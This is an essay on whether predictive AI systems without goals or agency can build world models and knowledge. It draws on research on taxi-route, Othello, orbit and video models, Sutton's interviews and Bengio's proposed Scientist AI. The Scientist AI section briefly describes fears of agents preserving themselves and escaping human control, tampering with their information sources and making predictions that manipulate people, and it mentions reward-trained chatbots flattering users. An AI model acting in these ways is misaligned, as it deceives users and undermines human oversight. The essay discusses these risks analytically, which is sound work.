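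The main test relies on the fact that what a driver can do next depends on where she is, not how she got there. If two routes lead to the same corner on the way to the same destination, any directions that are legal after one are legal after the other. The compression score is the proportion of such pairs of routes that the network treats alike. A second score measures how often the network correctly distinguishes directions that are legal from one place but not from another.

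| Training routes | Next turn legal | Current intersection readable by a probe | Same place treated alike | Different places told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with varied street speeds | nearly 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

Vafa and colleagues also drew a map from the third network's routes. It contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. When they added errors to routes from the real map at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan, so occasional errors alone don't explain the distortions.

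The same weakness appeared when the researchers forced detours. Without interference, the network trained on the shortest routes reached its destination by a legal route 99% of the time. Its success rate fell to 66% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, and to 6% when they replaced 10%. The network trained on random walks still succeeded 51% of the time when they replaced 75% of its turns.

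Random walks produced the best training data, perhaps because they eventually go down every street, including the many side streets that a driver who always takes the shortest route never explores. The third network, which was trained on these walks, also had far more data, with 91 million routes compared with 2.9 million for the first. But the second network had 31 million and did no better than the first on the compression test, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello. A network trained on championship games usually failed to recognise when two openings led to the same board, while one trained on random games did well, though it also had many more games to learn from. If variety in the data is part of the reason, then the goals of the people who produce the data can limit what a passive learner gets from it.

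### Whether the network had a map after all

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the network trained on random walks and reached a different conclusion. From this activity, they could identify the current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections they tested. A probe given the activity and a legal turn identified the next intersection 89.2% of the time, even for intersections the probe hadn't trained on, which suggests that the network also represents the streets.

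To test whether the network used this map, they chose pairs of intersections that were each one turn from the same destination, but in different directions. They let the network follow a route to one intersection and then edited its activity to represent the other. In 93% of 200 cases, it predicted the correct turn from the second intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so only 8% of the time when they put in a random intersection instead.

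Beckmann and colleagues attribute the strange map implied by the network's routes to the way it keeps track of its position. The network stores several thousand intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. If the pattern for the true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the network then predicts a turn that is legal at that intersection but may not be legal at the true position. This happened mostly in situations that training had hardly covered. The destinations in the original mapping test were typically 32 turns away, compared with 9 in the training data.

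They also examined 146 of the route pairs from the compression test. In all 146, including the 94 that failed the test, the network's activity correctly represented both routes as ending at the same intersection. The failures came later, when long continuations led the network into unfamiliar situations.

When the researchers kept strengthening the pattern for the correct position, the proportion of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. The success rate with detours rose only from 63% to 72%, so errors in tracking position were probably not the network's only problem.

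Beckmann and colleagues make a good case that this network has an accurate map. But the original criticism still holds for the networks trained on the shortest and nearly shortest routes, where the same method could reliably identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections. It also matters little to someone relying on a network for directions whether its map is wrong or it keeps losing track of its position on an accurate one.

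They also found that the network represents the direction of the destination. When they removed this representation, the network still made legal turns but rarely reached distant places. The "destination" of a random walk is just where it happened to end. The network represents destinations because this helps it predict the next turn. It doesn't need to have the destination as a goal, just as a biographer can work out what her subject was aiming for without wanting it herself.

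Other researchers have changed what the network has to predict. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes networks that also predict their own next internal state. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two networks of the same size, this extra task raised a probe's accuracy in recovering the streets from 81.9% to 94.8%, but success with detours rose by only one percentage point. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) uses the taxi routes to test networks that predict several steps at once, because predicting a single step can hide broken routes. These changes make prediction more demanding without making the network an agent.

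### Orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses. His laws predicted where a planet would be, but it was Isaac Newton who explained the orbits by a force that also applies to falling stones and tides:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts as well as Kepler has also learned Newton's law of gravitation.

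Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network to predict the next position of each planet. On systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained it a little further on a new task and examined how it generalized beyond the new examples. This method is reasonable because a new task can reveal differences in knowledge that the original task does not. For example, two porters at Leeds station may both know the timetable by heart, but if the line floods at York, only a porter who also knows how the lines connect can say which other trains will be late.

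In one test, Vafa and colleagues gave the network 1% of the true forces on the planets in our solar system, and it predicted the rest badly. In another, they trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 systems, then used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. For a comparison model given the true masses, velocities and positions, the program found Newton's law in every sample.

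The comparison was not entirely fair, because a planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same orbit whatever its own mass. The positions therefore contained very little information about the planet's mass, which is one of the quantities in Newton's formula. A physicist with the same data could work out each planet's acceleration but would struggle to find the force on it. This may explain why the network got the masses wrong, but not why some of the formulas omitted distance, since the network received the positions of both the planet and the sun.

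Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had learned separate rules of thumb for separate tasks. They found something similar in Othello. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained networks on a few labelled games, and checked whether games that led to the same board received the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer (the usual design for language models) scored 0.70 if it had first learned to predict Othello moves and 0.71 if it had not. Some other designs scored better after learning to predict moves. The networks tended to treat two boards alike if they had the same legal moves, which are all that the next prediction depends on.

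The taxi network also represents intersections with the same legal turns in similar ways, but Beckmann and colleagues could still tell the individual intersections apart. They think this similarity helps, because if the network mistakes one intersection for a similar one, its next turn will probably still be legal. A network can therefore group situations by what can happen next and still have a detailed map.

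A lack of agency doesn't explain the failure with orbits. Vafa and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which Pablo Lemos and others recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network that was also trained on orbits and couldn't intervene in them. That network had a better inductive bias because Lemos's team, who already knew some physics, had built Newton's laws of motion into its design.

These results show that a network can predict accurately even when researchers cannot recover a model from it. A network that does contain a recoverable model may still be unable to use it reliably on new problems.

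| Network | Accuracy of prediction | What researchers recovered | Performance on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | 0.01% illegal moves | The board, with 1.7% of squares wrong | Good after forced moves, poor when learning new tasks about the board |
| Taxi, random walks | Nearly all turns legal | 99.6% of intersections | 51% success with three quarters of turns replaced |
| Taxi, shortest routes | Nearly all turns legal | 12.7% of intersections | 6% success with a tenth of turns replaced |
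| Orbits | Over 99.99% of variation in position | Five different false laws | Poor predictions of force |

### Imitating an experimenter

Lampinen and his colleagues at DeepMind gave their network a better chance with new problems by letting it experiment after training. Each problem had five variables, A to E, some of which affected others in ways that differed between problems. The network could set each variable to 4 or −4. It had five steps to experiment before being told to make one variable as high as possible.

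The network learned by imitating the records of an "expert", a program the researchers had written. The program set each variable in turn, worked out from the results which variables affected which, and then chose the best action for the goal. Lampinen and colleagues explain that the network's only task during training was to predict what the expert would do next.

To test whether the network had learned more than a list of known effects, the researchers left out of its training data every system in which D affected E, even indirectly. D and E could still be correlated in that data if a third variable affected both. The researchers then tested the network on systems in which D was the strongest influence on E. Suppose that setting D to −4 makes E rise sharply. If the instruction is to raise E, the network has to choose that action, although changing D never affected E in any of its training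 records.

The network earned close to the highest possible reward on these problems. Simpler rules would also have earned some reward. For example, the network could have repeated whichever action had been followed by the highest value of E, though a value may be high by chance, or it could have relied on the correlations it had observed. Its choices matched the expert's strategy significantly more often than they matched any of these rules.

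The network needed to experiment at test time. Lampinen and colleagues trained and tested another version that could only observe the variables changing by themselves, and it did much worse, though better than one that received no observations. We would expect this, because observation alone is usually consistent with several causal structures.

The variety of the training data also mattered. The original network had learned from 1,277 different causal structures. A network trained on only 428 did less well on new structures, and one trained on 195 did badly and increasingly overfitted its training data. In another experiment with ten variables, a signal indicated which five were relevant. The network learned to experiment on only those five, and did so even for combinations that had never occurred in training.

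This is good evidence that a system can learn how to experiment without experimenting while it learns. But the expert whose actions it learned from intervened and had goals, so the result is compatible with the weak thesis. If the records had contained only readings from five variables that nobody had manipulated, there would have been no strategy to imitate. Butlin, who doesn't count imitators as agents, would not count the trained network as an agent.

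### What explanations added

Another of their experiments used a game in which the player picks the odd one out. Objects differ in colour, shape and texture, and only one of these features counts in each round. In one version of the training data, the rewarded object was always unique in all three features, so the network could not tell from the rewards which one mattered. The researchers also trained the network to predict short explanations of each reward. When the explanations mentioned shape, it later picked the object with the unusual shape, and likewise for texture.

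So the explanations supplied part of the point of view that Popper said a learner needs, because somebody else had decided what to explain and the network only had to predict the words.

The team then tried the game, with the objects described in words, on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next token. Chinchilla could change one feature of an object to make it unique, choose that object, and find out whether it had earned a reward. After three such experiments, it had to choose among three new objects, each unique in a different way.

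The prompt began with four worked examples in which only two of the features counted, for instance colour and shape. In the test, the third feature counted. Chinchilla generalised to it when the examples included explanations and step-by-step reasoning, but not when they included only actions and results. The examples also had to include tests of every feature, in a fixed order. When the tests ended as soon as they identified the right feature, performance fell sharply if texture was the feature that never counted in the examples, because none of them included a test of texture.

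The researchers picked the best of ten prompts for each test, though they judged the prompts only on the two familiar features. They also acknowledged that their causal systems were small and had no feedback loops, and that active learning can be substantially better than passive learning. Chinchilla dates from 2022 and is far weaker than current models, but it is a better test of prediction alone because it had no further training. Its training text would have included many reports of other people's experiments, often with explanations.

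### Acting without learning the facts

One way to test whether acting gives a learner knowledge of its surroundings is to let it explore a room and check whether it learns what is there. In *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) put artificial agents in a simulated room full of coloured objects, such as chairs and teddy bears. All the agents earned a reward for visiting each object, and some also had to predict what they would see several steps ahead.

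The researchers trained a separate program to answer questions, such as "What shape is the red object?", from an agent's internal activity. They prevented this program from altering the agent, so the questions did not influence what the agent learned. When the agent only explored, the program answered 31% of all questions correctly. A program that received the questions but no information about the room scored 29%. When the agent also learned to predict images of the room in detail, the score rose from 31% to 60% overall, and from 4% to 72% on questions about shape.

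All the agents had received the information, because they had visited the objects repeatedly. The first kind retained little of it from moving around and earning rewards, while prediction led other agents to retain much more. But prediction didn't always help. Some agents had the easier task of telling the true future view from views from other rooms. They explored as well as the best predictors, but the questioning program scored only 32% with them.

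Das and colleagues describe the exploration as task-neutral, meaning that it didn't favour any particular question. The agents still learned to move in ways that earned later rewards, which gave them a goal in Butlin's sense, so the experiment isn't an example of learning without agency. It holds two kinds of agency fixed, having goals and intervening, and shows that they were not enough.

### Watching first and acting later

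Video gives a passive learner much more to learn from than a board game does, but it rarely includes a record of the commands that produced the movements in it. Engineers have therefore tried training a network on a large amount of ordinary video and then on a small amount of video that includes the commands.

The best-known example is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025. In the first phase of training, the network received more than a million hours of internet video with parts of each clip hidden. It had to predict a more abstract description of the hidden parts, computed by another part of the network, rather than every pixel. This meant it didn't have to predict details such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

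In the second phase, the researchers kept what this network had learned and trained a new part to predict how a scene would change after a given movement of a robot arm. They trained this part on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot that people operated by remote control, which is well under 0.01% of the length of the internet video.

The researchers then installed the system on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed nothing to its training data. They gave it a picture of the desired result, such as a cup in a new place. The system predicted the outcomes of many possible movements, carried out the one whose predicted outcome was closest to the picture, and repeated the process. It moved the arm to a given point every time. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Another system, which had learned to imitate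 robot operators, succeeded in 15% of attempts with the cup and 10% with the box.

These were short tasks, and for picking up and placing an object the researchers also supplied pictures of the intermediate stages. The rival system differed in other ways besides lacking internet video, so the comparison doesn't show how much the million hours of video contributed. But the system learned its model without trying any actions of its own, and could use that model to choose actions it had not copied from anyone. A person set its goals by supplying the pictures.

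Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues at DeepMind described in September 2025, took this approach further in the video game Minecraft. It learned to predict the game from about 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing. The researchers found that it needed the players' keystrokes for only about 100 of those hours to learn most of what the keys do. It then used reinforcement learning to practise on its own predictions of the game, without playing the real one. In the real game, it sometimes obtained a diamond, which can take more than 20,000 actions, but it succeeded in fewer than 1% of attempts. The goal-directed learning came after the predictive model and depended on it.

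Video alone teaches a network something about how objects behave. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues tested an earlier version of V-JEPA on pairs of clips in which one clip showed something physically impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. In one set of tests, the network's prediction error was higher for the impossible clip in 98% of pairs. Later that year Meta published a harder set with more complex scenes. Most systems did little better than chance on it, while people were almost always right. As with the taxi routes, success on the first test was a poor predictor of performance in less familiar situations.

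## The dispute over language models and over AI designed to have no goals

V-JEPA 2 learned how objects move by watching video, and people gave it goals afterwards. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, thinks a system has to start with a goal. He explained why in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about whether language models are a dead end.

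Sutton took prior knowledge to be a hint about what is true. In a conversation, he said, there must then be a right thing to say, and only a goal can make one reply right and another wrong. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward. He argued that a language model has no goal, so there is no right thing for it to say. It therefore has no ground truth, and what it picked up from its training text can't be prior knowledge.

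A goal makes some replies better than others, but the better replies may not be true. An estate agent who wants to let a flat with a damp wall will do best by telling visitors that the patch is an old stain. Similarly, if training rewards a chatbot for pleasing people, the "right" thing to say about a customer's bad poem, in Sutton's sense of the word, is that it is good.

A goal also seems unnecessary, and Sutton came close to admitting this. He said that someone who makes a model of the world predicts what will happen and then sees what happens, which provides ground truth without any reward. Later in the interview he described knowledge as being about what will follow if you do something, or about which events follow which. A creature that never acted could have the second kind of knowledge and check it by waiting to see what happens. Truth therefore needs a standard of correctness, which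 the world can provide even if nobody has a goal.

Patel asked whether next-token prediction wasn't an example of this, since the model makes a prediction and adjusts when it turns out wrong. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will do in response. When Patel suggested that predicting the next token was the model's goal, Sutton said it couldn't be, because the model doesn't influence the tokens by predicting them.

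Sutton and Patel seem to have been talking about different stages. During pretraining, the next token is already in the text, and the training procedure uses it to correct the model, so it is a ground truth, though Patel didn't use the term. Once the model is in use, the next token is its own output, as Sutton said, and nothing corrects it. Sutton is also right that predicting a text doesn't change it, but astronomers don't change eclipses by predicting them either.

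Sutton has a better objection, that language models predict what a person would say and not what will happen. How much this matters depends on the text. In a ship's log, an officer records the air pressure every four hours by copying it from a barometer, so a model has to predict the pressure to predict the next entry. If the model is predicting a letter from a passenger who wants to impress his brother, the most likely next words may describe a wave that never existed.

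### Knowledge that other people keep correct

Sutton also complained that nothing surprises a language model once it is in use, because it stays the same whatever happens. Patel pointed out that a model working on a math problem may write that its approach is wrong and start again, but Sutton meant a lasting change. He returned to this in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview. He still held that having a goal is central to the mind, but he now spoke of people putting knowledge into language models, and said that this knowledge stays correct because people check it during post-training and then freeze it.

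The objection that people have to keep a model's knowledge correct implies that the model has some knowledge, so it differs from the objection that there is no truth for the model to know. A person can also have knowledge without being able to update it. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories, and his knowledge of the world went out of date, but he could still talk about his childhood.

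Sutton and Javed, his former student, think that going out of date is a serious fault because the world is vastly more complicated than any mind in it, so every mind has to rely on approximations and revise them in new circumstances. For the same reason, they don't think synthetic data, meaning training examples generated by a program, can replace experience. Javed asked Sequoia Capital's interviewers who would generate the data if all the engineers at the AI companies went on holiday. He had in mind a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. Experts would have to work out what the drone needed to learn before they could write a program to teach it. This is a good argument that someone has to select the data, but it doesn't show that the learner must do so.

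Javed also gave the example of pronunciation, which a learner does seem to need to learn by acting. A teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but can't tell him how to move his tongue to say it. Javed said that if he moved his mouth exactly as Sutton does, a different sound would come out, because his mouth is a different shape. But this argument is about skills, and the child can know that Paris is the capital before he can pronounce it.

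Sutton thinks such skills are most of what matters, and that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely, so the young have to imitate their elders. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to trial and error. People still learned some of what they know from others who had already made the mistakes, though Sutton may be right about how much animals learn by imitation and how much by trial and error.

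### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that language models fail for another reason: a system trained only on the form of a language, its marks or sounds, can't learn what the language means. They defined meaning as the relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate with them, which is usually about something outside language.

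They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages by an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict how one islander will answer the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one islander in the other's place. She doesn't notice as long as she only wants to chat. Then she sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it can only send something vague and encouraging. Finally a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, but the octopus can't help.

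The octopus has agency. Bender and Koller say that it cuts the cable because it is lonely, and it then has to keep up a deception. But it has no contact with coconuts or bears. If a crate of coconuts sank past it with the word stencilled on the side in Morse code, it could learn what "coconut" refers to without having chosen or asked for anything. So if the argument works, it shows that a learner needs a certain kind of data, but not that it needs to act.

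The bear turned out to be a poor example. Bender and Koller had given the plea for help with the bear to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got useless answers. In 2020 the writer Gwern Branwen gave it to GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, and got some usable advice. Bender and Koller could reply that many people have written about what to do when a bear attacks, and that an octopus that had overheard enough of these messages would also sound helpful, but most people who know what to do about bears also learned it from others.

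Those people, however, know what a bear is. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen use an idea from the philosopher Hilary Putnam to argue that this difference may matter less than it seems. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he was still talking about elms, because other people who used the word could tell them apart. A model's words may refer to things in the same way, through the people who wrote its training text. But Putnam had seen trees, and he meant to use the word as other people did. It is hard to say whether a model has any such intention.

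Another reply is that a text predictor may learn how concepts are related and lack only their connection to the world. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) tested this by showing language models small grids made of text, with examples of what a word such as "left" meant there. The smaller models learned little from this. The largest, a version of GPT-3, could also apply some related words, such as "right", without examples. If such models generally work this way, a text predictor might need only a few labelled examples to connect its words to the world.

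Bender and Koller also discussed a model that learns from computer programs without seeing what the programs do. They admitted that programmers often include tests, which state what a piece of code should return, and that a learner might recover some meaning from these. William Merrill and colleagues (2021) showed that if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, a learner can in principle work out which expressions mean the same from statements that one expression equals another. If the value can depend on context, there are languages for which no program could do this. Ordinary language has many words whose reference depends on context, such as "here" and "tomorrow", but Merrill and colleagues did not establish whether English is one of the languages for which the task is impossible.

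### Predicting what people wrote in 1633

Teppo Felin argued against Yanai and Lercher that nobody can explore data without a hypothesis, and he makes a similar argument about machines. In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), he and Matthias Holweg contrast prediction from data with human thought, which they say starts from theories about causes. They imagine a language model in 1633, the year of Galileo's trial, trained on everything published by then. Most of those texts placed the earth at the centre of the universe, so the model would presumably do the same.

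This shows what can go wrong when a system predicts text, but a system that predicted the positions of the planets would not be influenced by how many authors held each opinion. It might not have reached Galileo's view either, because Tycho Brahe's scheme, in which the other planets circle the sun while the sun circles the earth, predicted much the same positions.

Felin and Holweg's other main example is the aeroplane. In 1900, the available evidence suggested that people would not fly heavy machines any time soon, and eminent scientists said so. The Wright brothers believed otherwise. They divided the task into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering, and when the published figures for lift proved unreliable, they built a wind tunnel and measured it themselves. No one could have reliably predicted those measurements from existing books. The example is good evidence that new knowledge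 often requires intervention, and that people may need to hope for something unlikely before they will intervene. But the Wrights' hope wasn't yet knowledge. Their tests distinguished them from the many inventors who were just as confident about machines that never left the ground.

Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul (2024) take a middle position in *From Task Structures to World Models*. They grant that language models have "instrumental knowledge", which a system has because it can perform tasks by generating the next word. People also have worldly knowledge, which relies on structured models of things such as objects, forces and other minds. Yildirim and Paul suggest that a language model may recover some worldly knowledge when its tasks make this worth the computation. For example, a network might not need a map of a city to continue the shortest routes through it, but a map would be more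 useful if the network also had to handle detours. People can set these tasks, so neither kind of knowledge obviously requires the system to want anything.

Paul has also proposed a taxonomy of knowledge that extends from worms to language models. If there are several kinds of knowledge, a worm could know how to find food and a language model could know facts about Peru, without either having the other's kind of knowledge.

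### What philosophers and computer scientists think

Fierro and colleagues asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, whether language models know things. They could also answer that they were undecided or found the question unclear, so the figures for each profession don't add up to 100%.

| | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
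|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Could they in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists denied that anything non-human can know. The survey was small (11% of the philosophers is about six people) and dates from 2024, when models were much weaker. It also asked about language models in general, so it doesn't show what respondents think of a model that has only been pretrained.

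The two professions also preferred different definitions of knowledge. About half of the philosophers rejected the view that knowledge is simply true belief, while about half of the computer scientists accepted it. The most popular definition among the philosophers was that knowledge comes from intellectual virtue, which 62% of them and 57% of the computer scientists agreed with. Zagzebski's definition is of this kind, which is the hardest for a system without motives to satisfy.

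Whether a language model knows something can depend on the definition of knowledge, as a small test by Fierro and colleagues shows. They asked Llama 3, an open model from Meta, whether platypuses are mammals, and it answered yes. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't. Llama 3 didn't know that platypuses are mammals if knowledge requires a belief to be consistent with everything else the believer accepts. It did know if knowledge requires a justification, because it correctly explained which features of mammals a platypus has when they asked for its reasons. Many people would give the same three answers if asked quickly, and we would normally say that they knew the platypus was a mammal but had forgotten that some mammals lay eggs.

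### An AI that is supposed to understand without wanting

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, agree with Sutton that a language model has no goals after pretraining, but they consider this an advantage. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, led the work. He and his colleagues fear that highly capable AI agents would try to preserve themselves and might escape human control, so they propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world and answer questions about it without trying to change it. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea.

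The system would have two parts. A world model would propose theories about what causes what and give each a probability. An inference machine would use those theories to estimate the probability of any answer, Y, to a question, X. In symbols, if D is the data and T is a theory, the system would aim at

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(Y \mid X, T)\,P(T \mid D), \qquad P(T \mid D) \propto 2^{-\ell(T)}\,P(D \mid T)$$

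where ℓ(T) is the length of the theory in bits. Each extra bit halves a theory's initial probability, so the system favours simple theories unless the data favour a longer one.

Suppose an engineer asks whether closing a valve at a waterworks will cause a flood, and there are two theories of how the pipes connect. The second is three bits longer, so it starts with an eighth of the first theory's probability, but it makes the existing records four times as likely. The first theory therefore ends up twice as probable, at two thirds against one third. If it implies a 5% chance of a flood and the second implies 80%, the answer is

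$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.05 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.8 = 0.3$$

A system that used only the better theory would say 5%, and the engineer might close the valve.

Scientist AI would also distinguish the claim that somebody wrote something from the claim that it is true. If its data included a flat-earth pamphlet, it would look for what caused the author to write it, which might be a mistake or a wish to sell pamphlets, and would separately estimate the probability that the earth is flat. This would help with the problem that a language model can predict a text perfectly by being wrong about the world. In virtue epistemologists' terms, the system's function would be to represent the world accurately, although nobody would have given it a desire to do so.

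Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Affordances are what a system can do. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but can't move, may be very intelligent but have no affordances. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could only give probabilities. It would also start afresh with every question, so it couldn't pursue a plan across answers.

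If an AI designed to have no goals worked, it would be a strong counterexample to Sutton's claim that intelligence requires goals. But it is still largely a plan. The paper proposing it acknowledges that researchers have tried the methods for generating theories only in particular domains and with short theories, and have not yet shown that they work at the scale of the largest AI systems.

### Who chooses the question

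Science also requires experiments, and Bengio and colleagues have a proposal for these. The system would suggest experiments that are likely to reduce its uncertainty about which theory is right, and people would carry them out and give it the results. The value of an experiment *e* would be its expected information gain,

$$IG(e) = H(T) - \mathbb{E}_y\big[H(T \mid y, e)\big]$$

where H measures uncertainty in bits and *y* is the result.

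For example, a baker's bread has stopped rising, and dead yeast, a cold kitchen and too much salt are equally likely causes. Her uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. If she stirs some of the yeast into warm sugar water, it will foam unless it is dead. There is a one in three chance that it won't foam, which would identify the cause. There is a two in three chance that it will, which would leave two causes and one bit of uncertainty. The expected remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.667 bits, and the expected gain is 1.585 − 0.667, or about 0.92 bits. Using a different tin would gain nothing, because the loaf would be flat under all three theories.

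The baker can use this calculation to choose a test only because she has already decided what she wants to explain. If she asked her next thousand customers what day of the week they were born, she would gain about 2,800 bits. That is three thousand times as much information as she would get from testing the yeast, but it has nothing to do with bread. People can use information gain to choose an experiment once they have chosen the theories, but not to decide which theories are worth testing. A designer could program the system to prefer facts that help predict many other facts, and it would then ignore the birthdays. But it might also ignore the bread, and the designer would still have chosen that preference.

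This is close to Popper's claim that observation needs a chosen object and a problem. In the plan for Scientist AI, people provide both. They also perform the interventions, so the system only helps to select the data. Although Scientist AI would have no goals, a person could ask it to justify each step of an explanation, and then to justify the justification, as scientists do with one another. Animals can't give such reasons, even those that have goals, like the plover. As with language models, though, giving reasons might not be enough to make Scientist AI answerable for its beliefs.

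### Whether answering is already acting

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) objects that a system that answers questions in a persistent world is an agent, because people act on its answers and their actions affect the world it has to describe next. Bengio and colleagues accept that even a system that only answers questions "may be viewed as an agent" for this reason.

The difficulty is greatest when a prediction can make itself true. Suppose a government asks a system how likely savers are to rush to withdraw their money from a certain bank, and publishes the answer. If the system's estimate is 5%, savers will stay calm and the probability will be 5%. If it is 90%, they will queue at the doors and the probability will be 90%. Both answers are accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one to give.

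The proposed remedy is to ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer. That question has one correct answer, but the government will see the answer, so this may not be what it wants to know. The designers would also train the system on a fixed set of data, so that the system couldn't improve its score by changing the world.

But a device can affect what people do without having a goal, as a bedside thermometer affects what a nurse does. If trained on fixed data, the system also wouldn't be an agent by Butlin's criterion, because it couldn't learn from the effects of its answers. The danger would return if developers kept retraining it on data from a world its answers had influenced, and selected whichever version predicted most accurately. That process could favour versions whose answers made people more predictable, even if nobody intended it. So the objection is a sound warning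 about how people might train and use such a system, but it doesn't prove that every answer is the act of an agent.

Branwen had raised a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). By "tool AI" he meant a system that only gives information and leaves people to act on it. He argued that companies would abandon such tools because waiting for a person to approve every step is slow, and that agents would also be better at learning. A learner has to decide which examples to study, where to look, how long to think and when to stop. Each decision uses time or computing power and affects what the learner can find out next, and reinforcement learning is a method for making such decisions well. The most efficient learner would then be an agent, even if it only answered questions.

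Scientist AI would have to make some of these decisions too. Bengio and colleagues want to train one network to propose informative experiments, and they want the system to think longer about hard questions. They also see a risk that the system could tamper with the sources of its information, so they would stop it from considering experiments that involve tampering. This precaution would be unnecessary if the system were indifferent to what it found out.

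Whether a system needs goals to choose its measurements depends on how it chooses them. A program that always tests the junction box in the middle follows a fixed rule, and needs a goal no more than a coin-sorting machine does. A system that has learned to ask for a dull measurement now because it will make a better one possible later is doing what Butlin calls instrumental behaviour. Branwen is probably right that this kind of learning would often be more efficient. That is a reason to expect the best learners to have goals of some kind, but it doesn't imply that a slower learner without goals knows nothing. The goals could also be limited to finding things out, although an agent with a strong goal of that kind may still do harm.

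### What deployed systems can show

Companies have mostly chosen to build agents, by rewarding pretrained models for results such as correct solutions and working programs. Sutton told Patel that a model working on mathematics can have the goal of finding a proof, and is in some way given that goal. His objection that language models have no goals therefore applies much better to models that have only been pretrained than to the systems people use.

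Deployed models also use tools. A model can select data by searching for a document. It can also intervene by changing one line of a program and running it again to see whether the error disappears, and the result then comes from a computer rather than from text an author wrote. So if such a system discovers the cause of the error, we can't conclude that prediction alone would have been enough, and if it fails, we can't attribute the failure to a lack of goals.

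Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. After reinforcement learning, the models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given many attempts, often hundreds. This suggests that pretraining had already supplied most of the solutions and that reward made the models more likely to produce them. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported in the same year that longer reinforcement learning let a model solve some problems that the original had never solved in any number of attempts, so reinforcement learning may sometimes do more than make existing solutions more likely.

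Either way, the reward may have contributed something that knowledge requires. If a model gets the right answer once in two hundred attempts and can't tell which attempt it was, it doesn't know the answer. Reliabilists would say the process that produced the answer isn't reliable enough. Training with a goal made that process more reliable here, though in other cases, such as the weather predictor, prediction is enough to do that.

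Even with reward and tools, these systems don't yet choose the purpose of research. In "Research acceleration" (September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated research intern. By this it meant a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities". The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

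Setting priorities is only one way of asking questions. Suppose a manager asks the intern why a program has become slower since Tuesday. To answer, it may have to ask which files changed, whether the slowdown depends on the size of the input, and whether the old version is still fast on the same machine. Collingwood narrowed his questions in the same way on his digs. But he also wanted to know about the Romans, whereas the intern would have investigated something else if the manager had asked. A junior archaeologist whose professor tells her which trench to dig is in much the same position as the intern, and she can still come to know what is in the trench.
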